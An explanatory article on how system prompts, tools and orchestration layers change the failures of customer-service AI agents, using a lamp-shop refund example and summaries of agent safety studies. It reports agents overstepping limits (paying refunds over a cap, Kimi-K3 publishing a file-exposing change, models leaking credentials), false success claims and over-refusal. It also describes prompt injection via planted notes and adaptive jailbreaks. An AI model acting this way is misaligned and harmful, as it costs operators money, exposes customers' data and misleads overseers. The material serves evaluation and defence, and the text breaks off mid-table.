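# How system prompts, tools and orchestration change the failures of customer-facing AI agents

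## What surrounds the model in a customer-facing agent

A customer-facing AI agent is software that uses a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text, to handle requests from a company's customers. Some agents only answer questions, while others can also look up orders, change addresses, issue refunds or block bank cards.

The operator is the business that deploys the agent, and the customer is the person who talks to it. Operators usually get the model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic and build the rest themselves. They write a system prompt, which holds standing instructions that come before the conversation and that the customer normally cannot see. They supply tools, which are functions in the operator's software that the model can request. They also run an orchestration layer, which is the software that assembles the model's input, executes its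 requests, routes work and checks output. Many papers call this layer a harness or a scaffold. A configuration is one exact combination of model version, system prompt, tools, knowledge sources and orchestration layer. A bare model is one that someone queries directly, without any of these additions.

Published tests often examine a model on its own, but customers use it only as part of a configured system. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) cites mixed evidence on how much the rest of that system changes the model's behaviour. Whatever the average effect, some failures can occur only when the model has tools to call and records to change.

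### A request for $180

Suppose an online lamp shop runs such an agent. A logged-in customer, Dana, writes that her $180 order came nine days late and asks for a full refund. The shop's rules allow the agent to refund at most $100 per order for late delivery. If a customer asks for more, the agent must refund nothing and pass the case to an employee. The agent has three tools: `look_up_order`, `issue_refund` and `escalate`.

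When Dana presses send, the orchestration layer puts together one long input containing the system prompt with the refund rule, a text description of each tool, any earlier messages and her new one. This input is the model's context, and the model has no other information about Dana or her order. Each tool description gives the tool's name, its purpose and a schema, which is the required format for its arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that these descriptions go into the system message and use up part of the limited context.

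The model's first output is a tool call, a structured request that software executes. This one names `look_up_order` and gives the order number, 4471. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The shop's code extracts the order number, queries the database and gets back a total of $180, a promised date of 1 September, a delivery date of 10 September and no earlier refunds. The orchestration layer then calls the model again with the entire first input, the tool call and its result. This repeats until the model returns something other than a tool call. The model never receives the code behind a tool. If a bug in `look_up_order` returns the wrong delivery date, the model has only that date to work with.

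On the second call, the model should request `escalate` with the order number, the amount and the reason. The software opens a ticket in the staff queue and returns the ticket number. On the third call, the model writes to Dana that an employee has to decide on refunds above $100 and that her case is in the queue. Dana sees only that message. The shop can keep the trace, the ordered record of messages, tool calls, tool results and changes to stored data in one run.

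Suppose that on the second call the model requests `issue_refund` with an amount of 180. No money has moved yet, because a tool call is only a request. The shop's code determines what happens next. If the refund function compares the amount with the limit, it returns an error, and the model can still escalate on the next call. If the function forwards every amount to the payment provider, Dana gets $180 and the agent has broken the rule. A format check does not help much here. OpenAI's strict mode ensures that arguments fit the schema, but if the schema requires only a number, 180 fits as well as 100.

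### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

The $100 limit can therefore sit in two places. In the system prompt, it is a sentence, and the model's training determines whether the model follows it. Developers publish documents on how their models should weigh such sentences. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude models to treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer, and a customer as a fairly trusted adult member of the public. In its example, an airline forbids its assistant to discuss the current weather. The model should comply without being given a reason, much as a new employee would assume that the airline does not want to seem to be giving advice about delays. Tool results and documents rank lower, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information rather than as orders. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes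 a similar ranking, called the chain of command.

These documents describe what the developers intend, but the loop itself does not stop a model from producing a tool call that contradicts its system prompt.

A limit in the refund function, by contrast, applies regardless of what the model outputs. Huyut recommends deterministic code over another model call for rules that come down to arithmetic, such as a date window or a cumulative cap. OpenAI similarly advises that if the application already knows which order the customer means, the refund tool should have no order-number field, and the code should fill in the number. With that design, Dana's agent cannot refund a stranger's order, however the conversation goes.

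Many rules can't be written as code. A shop may want its agent to apologise without admitting liability, or to notice when a complaint about a late lamp is really about a broken one. Such rules require judgement about language, which is the reason for using a language model, so they have to stay in the prompt.

### The system as M, H and E

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, a benchmark for office agents, write an agentic system as

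*S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*)

where *M* is the model, *H* is the orchestration layer and *E* is the environment, the stateful world on which actions operate. *M* maps a context to text, to an action request, or to both. *H* fixes which actions are available, what *M* receives about the world and which requests go through. *E* has a state *s*ₜ at each turn *t*, and for the lamp shop that state is the contents of the order database, the payment account and the staff queue.

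In each turn, *H* builds an observation *o*ₜ from the state and the history so far. *M* receives it and returns text and perhaps an action request *a*ₜ. *H* parses and checks *a*ₜ and executes it if its rules permit, and the environment moves from *s*ₜ to *s*ₜ₊₁. In Dana's case, *s*₀ contains a late order, no refund and no ticket. The lookup *a*₀ only reads data, so *s*₁ equals *s*₀. The escalation *a*₁ adds a ticket, producing *s*₂, the state in which the run should end. If *a*₁ had been the $180 refund, the state would have stayed the same if *H* blocked the call and included the refund if it did not.

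Authors disagree about where *H* ends. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) draws the widest boundary. It includes everything except the model itself, such as system prompts, tool descriptions, the choice of model settings, and the file systems and browsers in which an agent works. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) excludes the model's weights, its training data and the target environment, and divides the rest into eight components. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists six components, including a store for the task's state and a verification layer. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) sets four necessary and sufficient conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; a tool interface; management of what enters the context; and control mechanisms. All four must operate while the task is running, so a program that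 blocks a bad message before Dana sees it would count as part of *H*, but one that grades yesterday's conversations would not.

In the refund example, it is convenient to count the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the code that handles tool calls as part of *H*, and the database and payment provider as part of *E*. The $100 check could be in either. The limit goes unenforced if the operator assumes that the payment system enforces it while the payment system's engineers assume that the agent does.

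The same *M* can carry different risks depending on what surrounds it. Without a refund tool, *M* cannot overpay anyone. If *H* keeps a memory across conversations, *M* may treat a risky request as a continuation of earlier, legitimate work. If *H* feeds in email or web pages, strangers can put text into the context.

### What a test can observe

A tester who has only *M* can paste in the shop's rule and Dana's message and read the answer. Suppose the model replies that the amount exceeds its limit and that a colleague will take over. The text of the reply is correct, but it does not show whether the model would have called `escalate` if the tool had been available, whether the call would have included the right order number, or whether a ticket would have appeared in the queue. If the tester adds the tool descriptions to the input, they can inspect the request *a*₁, but not its execution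 or the resulting state.

To observe those, the tester has to run *H* against some *E*, normally a copy of the shop's systems with invented orders and no real money. The test also needs a customer, often a second language model that plays Dana with a set goal and, unlike a fixed script, can answer the agent's questions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of such a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. The guide also sketches a refund test, which checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund call carried an amount of at most 100, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A language model grades the tone. In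 Dana's case, the expected final state is instead no refund and an open ticket.

Text and state can come apart in either direction, as Bisconti and colleagues point out. An agent can send a reassuring message while it weakens an approval rule, and it can produce alarming text without changing anything. Dana's request could end in at least these ways:

| Stored data at the end | What Dana reads | Result |
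|---|---|---|
| Open ticket, no refund | An employee will decide | Correct |
| Refund of $180 | Her $180 is on its way | Violation |
| Refund of $180 | The agent cannot refund this order | Violation that the conversation conceals |
| No ticket, no refund | The agent cannot help her | Over-refusal |
| No ticket, no refund | An employee will decide | Over-refusal and false success |

A violation is an action or message that the operator's rules forbid. An over-refusal is a failure to do something the rules allow or require, such as issuing a refund or escalating a case. A false success is a claim by the agent that a task is done when the stored data show it is not. A reader who has only the conversation cannot tell the first row from the last.

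Violations and over-refusals need separate counts, because if the shop counts only violations, an agent that turns every customer away gets a perfect score. Bisconti and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing safety failures from capability failures. In a safety failure, a system can operate its environment and uses that ability to bring about a risky state. In a capability failure, it calls the wrong tool, misreads a record or changes nothing. A low rate of unsafe outcomes therefore means little until the tester also knows how often the agent completes harmless tasks.

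### Where a failure comes from

Suppose the shop finds an improper refund of $180 in its records. The cause may lie in any of three places, and each needs a different repair.

An agent's failure may come from a weakness the model already had. Say the shop accepts complaints only within 30 days of delivery, and the model miscounts the days. A bare model would only write a wrong sentence, which its reader may notice and ignore, but an agent that makes the same mistake pays out money. Tests of the bare model can reveal the error, but not what it will cost the shop. A better model or a date calculation in code may fix it.

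Other failures arise from combining parts that each work as intended. Suppose that orders have a free-text notes field, which `look_up_order` returns, and that an employee once typed "full refund approved" there about one item in an order. When the customer later requests a refund for a different item in that order, the database returns the note, the model takes it into account, as it should, and the refund tool pays the requested amount. Nobody approved that payment, and no test of *M* alone would contain the note. Bisconti and colleagues trace a class of new risks to loops of this kind, which mix trusted instructions with outside data and with tools that take actions.

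An agent can also expose faults in ordinary software. For example, a refund function may never check whether an order belongs to the person asking. For years that did no harm, because only employees could use the function, and they had the customer's file open. Once the agent can call it, anyone with a chat window can try a stranger's order number. Or the function may check each payment against a $100 limit but never check the total, so Dana can get her $180 through two $90 refunds. A model that resists every manipulation would make trouble less likely, but the fault would remain and should be fixed in the function. Whether software checks who is asking is also the central question in the Instagram account takeovers.

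Real incidents can have more than one of these causes. One way to separate them is to change one part at a time, for example by asking the bare model the same question, removing the note from the tool result, or calling the refund function without the model.

### Failures with and without an attacker

None of the examples so far depends on a dishonest customer. Dana is annoyed, but her claim is true. The customers in Huyut's simulated bank are ordinary or impatient, and after a refusal they push back with reasons that do not change the rule.

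An attacker can use the same routes on purpose. The simplest way is to lie in the chat. Dana might, for instance, pose as the shop's manager and announce a new limit of $200. Anthropic wants its models to trust such a message only as much as they would trust a customer's, unless something verifies it. A less direct way is to use the notes field. If customers can fill it in at checkout, Dana can write "full refund approved" there and then open a chat. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a ticket or a web page. The parts involved and the payment are the same as with the employee's stray note, but Dana intends the note to mislead the agent.

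Researchers who study attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted. A 5% attack success rate is worse than a 5% violation rate with honest customers, because attackers choose their wording and can try again. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of fifty attempts works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

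## How much wrapping a model changes its measured safety

To measure how much the parts around a model affect its safety, researchers give the same model the same tasks with and without an orchestration layer, or with several different layers, and compare the scores. The results seem to conflict. In one large experiment, the choice of layer accounted for 0.5% of the variation in safety scores. In another, attacks on one model succeeded more than four times as often under one layer as under a different one.

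### Six models and three layers

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on 2,617 items from four collections of published test questions:

- **BBQ:** 800 multiple-choice questions about short passages, where a stereotype suggests one of the answers. If the passage leaves the matter open, the safe answer is that nobody can tell.
- **TruthfulQA:** 817 multiple-choice questions of fact, with common misconceptions among the options.
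- **Sycophancy:** 500 multiple-choice questions of opinion in which the user pushes towards one answer. The safe answer resists the push.
- **XSTest and OR-Bench:** 500 requests, of which the model should answer 375 and refuse 125.

Each model received the test items under four conditions. The direct condition was a single call, with the test's instructions as the system prompt. The ReAct layer ran a loop like the one in Dana's lamp shop, with a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt as tools. In the critic layer, a second call to the same model checked the first answer for bias, flattery and factual errors, and the model could then revise the answer once. The map-reduce layer used one call to split the item into sub-questions, a separate worker call for each sub-question, and a last call to merge the workers' notes into an answer.

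Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance. The final data contain 60,112 scored answers after exclusions, mainly of 2,000 Gemini answers from the wrong model version. The table gives the share of safe answers in the direct condition and the percentage-point change under each layer. Gemini's row leaves out the sycophancy questions.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
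|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All answers | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Before collecting data, Gringras decided to treat a layer as equivalent to direct use if its pooled effect lay within 2 points either way. The 90% confidence interval runs from −1.19 to −0.30 for ReAct and from −1.37 to −0.28 for the critic. Both intervals fit inside the margin, which is evidence that the average effect is small. A non-significant difference alone would not have shown this, because the experiment might have been too weak to detect an effect.

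Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 queries in this mix of questions. Most of the drop came from BBQ and from TruthfulQA, where safe answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. Gringras used Claude Opus 4.6 to build much of the test software, which might have favoured that model's direct score. Without Opus, the drop is still 5.6 points.

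The equivalence of ReAct and direct use is good evidence about answers to questions but almost no evidence about refunds. None of the tools could change a customer's record, and only 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct runs with a step record (about 24%) contained any tool call. The ReAct layer called the model a second time only after a tool call, so roughly three quarters of the runs were a single model call with longer instructions.

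Although the critic's average effect was small, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer. Gains of 4.1 points on TruthfulQA and 2.1 on sycophancy helped offset this loss in the pooled figure. A follow-up with 300 BBQ questions suggests that the review instructions were a cause. When Gringras made their language about bias more aggressive, accuracy dropped in all six models, by between 2.3 and 22.0 points, and answers shifted towards "cannot be determined" even when the passage contained the answer. Similarly, adding a reviewer to catch improper refunds could make an agent escalate valid ones.

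### How map-reduce lost the answer options

The splitting call received each multiple-choice question with its answer options, but the sub-questions it wrote usually left the options out, and each worker received only its own sub-question. The last call received the complete question and options again, along with the workers' notes.

In an invented item in the style of BBQ, two colleagues, aged 25 and 70, leave a meeting, and one of them has forgotten a password. The possible answers to "Who forgot it?" are the younger colleague, the older colleague and "cannot be determined". A worker that receives only the sub-question "What suggests who forgot the password?" doesn't see the third option, which is a reminder that the passage may not settle the question. It may write a paragraph about age and memory, and the last call may then choose the older colleague because of that paragraph.

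To trace the loss, Gringras recorded the input to each call in 150 map-reduce runs. Option markers appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting call; some items had no options to begin with. The markers appeared in 0 of 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third.

Gringras tested the effect of restoring the answer options by appending them to every worker's input, with a note to consider them, and ran five models on 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA items. Out of 200 answers, Opus gave 189 safe ones when queried directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. Restoring the options therefore recovered (186 − 157) / (189 − 157), or 91%, of the loss. The recovery was 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2. Llama 4 recovered none of its loss, with 158 safe answers when queried directly and 143 under both versions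 of map-reduce.

The missing options explain much of the drop in scores for some models and none of it for another. The rest of the drop is harder to explain, because the restored text also changed the workers' instructions. Longer reasoning alone probably isn't the cause. When Gringras asked five models to reason step by step in a single call, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered the same models' scores on those items by between 5.5 and 30.0 points.

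Splitting a customer service message between model calls can drop a condition, much as it can drop the lettered options from a multiple-choice question. A customer might write, "Refund me, unless that cancels the replacement." If the orchestration layer passes only "refund the order" to one call, that call can follow its instruction correctly and still cancel the replacement.

### Why the question format moves the score

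Gringras then measured the effect of format directly, using 220 items that each had a multiple-choice version and an open-ended version. Five models produced 4,400 answers.

| Question set | With options | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

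A list of options changes the task. In the sycophancy questions, the model only has to pick the flattering answer from the list, whereas an open question makes it write its own reply. In a knowledge exam, the list helps because recognising a correct answer is easier than recalling it. Gringras offers these as possible explanations and did not test them separately.

The format also changes the scoring. Software reads the letter of a multiple-choice answer, but a second language model has to judge free text, so part of the gap may come from the judge. The format can also change which model does better. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 did better than Opus with answer options, 57.1% to 42.1%, and worse without them, 60.0% to 75.0%.

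The losses under map-reduce are compatible with the higher open-ended scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, because map-reduce withheld the options for only part of the process. Workers wrote notes without seeing the options, and the last call then had to choose among the options. When Gringras instead gave three workers the complete question and merged their answers, the pooled multiple-choice score was 772 of 1,100, the same as without the extra calls.

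Comparing a bare model with an agent can mislead if the bare model answered multiple-choice questions and the agent wrote free text. That difference in format could produce a gap of 5 to 20 points even if the agent's tools and business rules had no effect.

### Agents under attack

The results change when someone is deliberately trying to misuse the model. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put four GPT models inside five research agents for chemistry and biology. They sent 50 requests for harmful chemistry help to each bare model and to each agent, and counted how often they received that help. Their strongest test was an adaptive attack, in which a program rewrites a request based on the target's earlier replies and tries again.

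The adaptive attack succeeded against bare GPT-5.5 on one of 50 requests (2%). Inside the five agents, the same model gave harmful help on 38% to 60% of requests. The rate for GPT-5.6-Luna rose from 10% bare to between 28% and 66% inside the agents, and the rate for GPT-6-Luna rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 56% bare, and its rate inside the agents ranged from 20 points lower to 20 points higher.

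Some agents weakened refusals even when Lee and colleagues sent the harmful requests as written. GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on 2% of these requests without an agent, 20% and 24% inside two of the agents, and 72% inside a third. The rate hardly changed inside the other two. But one agent made a simple rewording of the requests less successful against all four models, by 6 to 14 percentage points.

Fifty requests is a small sample, and Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once. GPT-5.5 also judged all the answers, including its own. Still, the gap between 1 success and 19 or more is too wide to attribute to chance. The experiment can't isolate which part of an agent was responsible, because each agent had its own instructions, context, tools and sequence of calls.

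Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, compared orchestration layers with one another. Each of their 128 cases combines a harmless job, such as setting up a connection or reviewing messages, with an indirect prompt injection, for example a planted instruction to disclose a secret. Everything happens in a sandbox with simulated services. Four models ran on all three layers, with these attack success rates:

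| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

The fourfold difference is for GLM-5.2, whose attack success rate was 54.7% on one layer and 12.6% on the other. The model completed 92.9% of the harmless tasks on Nanobot and 95.3% on OpenClaw, so a general failure to complete tasks does not explain the lower rate. Bai and colleagues describe one pair of runs in which the model released credentials on OpenClaw and rejected the corresponding request on Nanobot. They suspect that the layers differ in how they present the source of a text and the authority behind it, but they did not vary those features one at a time. A language model, GPT-5.4, labelled the outcomes and agreed with rule-based checks of attack success in 89.7% of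 a sample. The 10.3% disagreement is far too small to produce the 42-point gap.

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread among coding agents in *V³AST-Bench*, which used stricter scoring. Software checked whether harm had occurred, and every risky task had a harmless twin. A task counted towards the safety score only if the agent completed the twin in all four runs, and the agent failed the task if it caused harm in any of four runs. GLM-5.3 failed 28.4% of tasks under the lightest layer, Mini-SWE-agent, and 77.0% under OpenAI's Codex, although it passed 96.2% of the twins under both. Kimi-K3's failure rate stayed between 36.5% and 43.6% across all five layers.

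One of their traces shows a possible mechanism. The Codex system prompt tells the agent to keep going until it has fully resolved the query. When a user asked for a change that would open internal files to anyone with a link, Kimi-K3 noted the exposure in its reasoning and considered pausing, then cited the instruction to work autonomously and published the change. In another run with the same configuration, it stopped. Such instructions can't account for the whole spread, because Kimi-K3's overall rate under Codex was only 4 points higher than under Mini-SWE-agent, which has no such instruction. Feng and colleagues also switched off the approval steps in Codex and Claude Code, so their rates don't describe those products with the protections on.

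### A null result for coding agents

In contrast, Huyut cites *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) for finding nearly identical rates of harmful violations under three agent frameworks. *SABER* contains 716 tasks in sandboxed software projects and judges agents by the commands they run and the state they leave behind. Some tasks contain planted instructions. Others have no attacker, and the agent has to avoid a destructive shortcut or notice a warning in the project files while carrying out a reasonable request.

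These agents acted on files and databases, so giving a model tools evidently doesn't automatically produce large differences between layers. The differences were possibly small because the models did badly with every layer. Even the best of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested had a harmful-violation rate above 54%, and a layer can't make a model less cautious if it wasn't cautious to begin with. The weakest model in the experiment by Feng and colleagues fits this explanation, since its failure rate was between 89.4% and 97.7% with every layer. But GLM-5.2's failure rate varied widely between layers around a middling average, so a high failure rate alone doesn't show whether the layer will matter.

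### How 0.5% and fourfold can both be true

The two headline figures use different units. Score every safe answer 1 and every unsafe answer 0. If a share *p* of all answers is safe, the variance of the scores is *p*(1 − *p*). With *k* layers of equal size and a safe share *p*ᵢ under layer *i*, the part of the variance that goes with the layer is

[ (1/*k*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *p*)² ] / [ *p*(1 − *p*) ]

Gringras reports a loss of 7.3 points under one layer and also "0.5% of variance", and these describe the same result. The four pooled rates, including direct use, were 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%. Their mean is 73.65%, and their average squared distance from it is 0.00086. The total variance of individual answers is 0.7365 × 0.2635, or 0.194. Dividing the first variance by the second gives 0.44%, close to the reported figure. The share is small because individual answers vary for many other reasons,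 including which question the model got. The choice among the four question sets alone accounted for 15.1% of the variance.

A ratio can make a difference look larger in the same way. If one layer gives unsafe answers 0.5% of the time and another 2%, the difference is fourfold, but by the formula it accounts for 0.46% of the variance.

The difference in units explains only part of the gap between the two headline results. For GLM-5.2, the differences among the three rates in the table above account for about 15% of the variance, about thirty times Gringras's figure. If the rates of all four models are averaged first, the layer's share in the same experiment drops to about 3%. Much of the gap therefore comes from looking at a single model, the one with the largest spread.

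Averages shrink effects most when models move in opposite directions. Say the lamp shop gives two models 100 refund cases each, first as plain questions and then as jobs for the finished agent:

| | Correct when bare | Correct as an agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 75 | −15 |
| Model B | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Average | 75 | 75 | 0 |

The effects on the two models average to zero, but a shop that uses model A still gets 15 more wrong decisions per hundred. Results on Gringras's sycophancy questions came close to this pattern. Under map-reduce, the pooled score rose by 0.4 points, while Opus's score fell by 16.8 and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. Huyut's banking experiment also found modest pooled differences and larger ones within single models.

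Even with the same model and layer, the layer's measured effect can depend on whether harmful requests are sent as written or refined by an adaptive attack. In Lee and colleagues' data, GPT-5.5 in the agent STELLA was no more likely than the bare model to comply with harmful requests as written, but under the adaptive attack its compliance rate was 52 percentage points higher. A layer may add only a few situations in which the model fails to refuse. Someone who sends a request once would rarely hit one, but an attack that learns from each reply searches for them.

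The difference between scoring text and scoring actions does not explain all four results. Gringras scored answers and Bai and colleagues scored actions, and their results fit the idea that text is safe and actions are dangerous. But Lee and colleagues found very large effects in what their agents wrote, and Hu and colleagues found almost none in their agents' actions. No experiment here varies the type of task, the model and the presence of an attacker separately, so nobody can yet say how much each contributes.

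### Does a model's answer predict what an agent does?

Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what is right or what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such tests can't support conclusions about agents. A questionnaire about extraversion is useful in psychology only if people who score high also behave in an extraverted way. By the same standard, a safety questionnaire is useful for agents only if a model's answers match its behaviour inside an orchestration layer. They call the assumption that the two match scaffold-generalization, and they think test designers rely on it without showing that it holds.

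They argue first that a questionnaire gives a model different input from what an agent would receive. In their example, a model is told that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it has the means to copy itself, then is asked whether it would. An agent in that position would get an office chat about lunch, a fire safety policy, a list of files and an email that mentions the replacement in passing. Nobody would point out that it had a decision to make. The questionnaire also allows only a yes or a no, while an agent can do anything its tools permit, see the results and continue from there. Finally, a question about hypothetical behaviour assumes that the model can predict its own behaviour and reports it accurately.

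A questionnaire based on the lamp shop would include the question "The limit is $100 and a customer wants $180. Do you pay?" The question already puts the limit and the amount together, which is the hard part. In the shop itself, the agent has to find the total in a database record, connect it with a rule many lines earlier, and keep to the rule when Dana objects.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that whether the assumption holds is still an open empirical question, but Bai and colleagues' model rankings strongly support them on one point. GLM-5.2 is safer than MiniMax M3 on Nanobot (12.6% to 26.8%, where lower is safer) but less safe on OpenClaw (54.7% to 31.2%). A test that gives each bare model a single score has to rank one above the other, and that ranking will be wrong for either Nanobot or OpenClaw. Better test questions can't fix this, because the order depends on which layer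 is wrapped around the models.

There is also direct evidence that a model can see a problem and still fail to avoid it. MiniMax M3 on OpenClaw identified a security risk in 97.9% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 31.2%. The model would have scored nearly full marks on a questionnaire that asked it to spot the danger. Hu and colleagues report a starker contrast for GPT-5.4. It had an unsafe rate of 0.0% on HarmBench, a test of plainly harmful requests, while every model they ran in their software projects had a harmful-violation rate above 54%. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the two tests pose different problems, and a model that refuses every request for a weapon can still delete the wrong database.

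In Gringras's equivalence results, answers barely changed on average under ReAct and the critic. This shows that a model's answers can stay nearly the same when the model is wrapped, but not whether they predict its actions, because the agent's task was still to answer the question. Better evidence for the questionnaire's defenders comes from GPT-6-Luna in the chemistry experiment. When Lee and colleagues sent the harmful requests as written, its rates inside the five agents stayed within 2 points of the bare model's. For that model and that kind of request, the bare test would have been a good guide, but the operator would have had to test the agents to know that.

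A bare model's score is therefore not a valid estimate of an agent's failure rate, but the bare test is still useful. Lee and colleagues recommend running it alongside the test of the agent, because comparing the two separates a weakness the model already had from one that appeared with the added layer.

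## System prompts: rules that are not followed and business goals that harm customers

The comparisons so far changed a whole orchestration layer at once. The system prompt is the part of that layer that every operator writes, and editing one sentence of it can change what an agent does.

Labels in the model's input usually show which text comes from the operator and which from the customer, and training on examples has taught the model to give the operator's text more weight. Developers do not program this precedence, as Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in a study of how reliably models follow system prompts, so it can fail by accident or because someone deliberately tries to break it. The labels can also be missing. The published input format of DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025, puts the system prompt at the start of the conversation with nothing to identify it.

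Developers intend the system prompt to take priority over the customer's messages, and those messages to take priority over tool results. Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy, after a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI.

Mu and colleagues tested models as an assistant that may only write sales emails. In one test, a user who couldn't work out how to cancel an Apple TV subscription asked for a cold email to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. GPT-4o declined and offered help with a sales email, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote the email. The researchers then trained the small model further on good and bad replies to system prompts, many of them from real assistants. Without any added code to check its replies, it then followed system prompts better than GPT-4o mini on all their tests.

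A model trained to defer to the operator can defer too little, breaking a rule that protects the shop and its customers, or too much, obeying an instruction that harms customers.

### Twenty rules at once

Suppose the lamp shop's prompt contains 20 rules, all of which apply in every conversation, and the model follows each one 98% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that a conversation breaks no rule is

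0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so about one conversation in three breaks at least one. To bring that down to one in twenty, the model would have to follow each rule about 99.7% of the time.

The failures are probably not independent. A long, angry message, for example, may cause the model to break several rules at once. If all the failures fell in the same 2% of conversations, the other 98% would have none. If no two failures ever fell in the same conversation, 20 × 2% = 40% of conversations would have a failure and 60% would have none. The share of conversations without a failure can therefore be anywhere from 60% to 98%, depending on how much the failures overlap.

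The assumed 98% is less reliable, partly because rules differ in difficulty. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) lists GPT-4o's success with single instructions, which ranges from 100% for adding a title or avoiding commas to 62% for a "specific character count". If one of the shop's 20 rules were that hard, the product would be 0.98¹⁹ × 0.62, or about 42%. GPT-4o is an old model and a lamp shop rarely needs exact character counts, but any rule that a model follows much less often than the rest would lower the product in the same way.

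How often a model follows a rule on its own is also a poor guide to how often it will follow the same rule in a long list. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025), who gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring a certain keyword. The strongest models' success rates held steady up to a point and then fell more sharply. Mu and colleagues added up to 20 rules of the form "if this happens, output that text" to the prompt of a text adventure game. The pass rates of all five models they tried, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, approached zero as the list grew. The test involved no attacker, no tools and no conflicting instructions. Those models are now well out of date, so the result shows that such failures can happen, not how a current model would handle 20 rules.

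Part of the decline comes from rules that make each other harder to follow. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gives the example of a reply with limits on its word count, its number of sentences and the length of each sentence. A reply can satisfy all three, but each limit leaves fewer ways to meet the others. The average conflict among instructions rose with their number in that experiment, though conflict did not account for the whole decline.

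*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tests independence directly. For two instructions *A* and *B*, it computes

*P*(*A* and *B*) − *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B*)

which is zero if following one has no bearing on following the other. Of 231 pairs, 15 were logically impossible, such as a limit of 50 words with a minimum of 150. Of the remaining 216, about 12% did significantly worse together than their separate rates predict. The exact share is uncertain, since the 95% interval printed beside it runs from 4.6% to 11.6% and leaves out the estimate itself. In one pair, the model had to write exactly five bullet points and include a section on its assumptions. That is possible, but the joint success rate was 0.00. Other pairs did better than predicted. An instruction to name sources worked well alongside one that required a particular section, apparently because the section gave the citations somewhere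 to go.

For a shop, the 67% may also be too low, because most rules apply only occasionally. A rule about late deliveries has no effect on a customer who asks for a bulb size. If only three rules apply to a conversation, the chance that the agent follows all of them is 0.98³, or 94%. The risk is highest when several rules apply at once, such as when a lamp bought as a gift arrives late and broken. Testing one rule at a time doesn't cover these conversations.

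### When the customer asks for something else

None of those experiments depends on a customer who wants what the rule forbids. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) built 2,688 test scenarios in which instructions conflict. In some, the user's request conflicts with the system prompt. In others, a tool returns an instruction that conflicts with the user's task. They ran 32 model configurations five times each. Average compliance was 84.6% in conflicts between the user and the system prompt, and 69.6% when the conflicting instruction came from a tool. When they removed the conflict with the user, the models passed 96.6% of the scenarios, so most of the failures come from the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task.

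They also tested three increasingly strict wordings of the same rule in the system prompt. The first only stated the rule. The second also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. The third also prescribed a refusal that the model had to give. The table shows compliance on 99 scenarios that all three versions share, in which the user openly asks the model to break the rule.

| Wording of the rule | Mean of 32 models | Qwen 3 235B | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5.2 |
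|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 78.3% | 33.1% | 70.1% | 85.2% |
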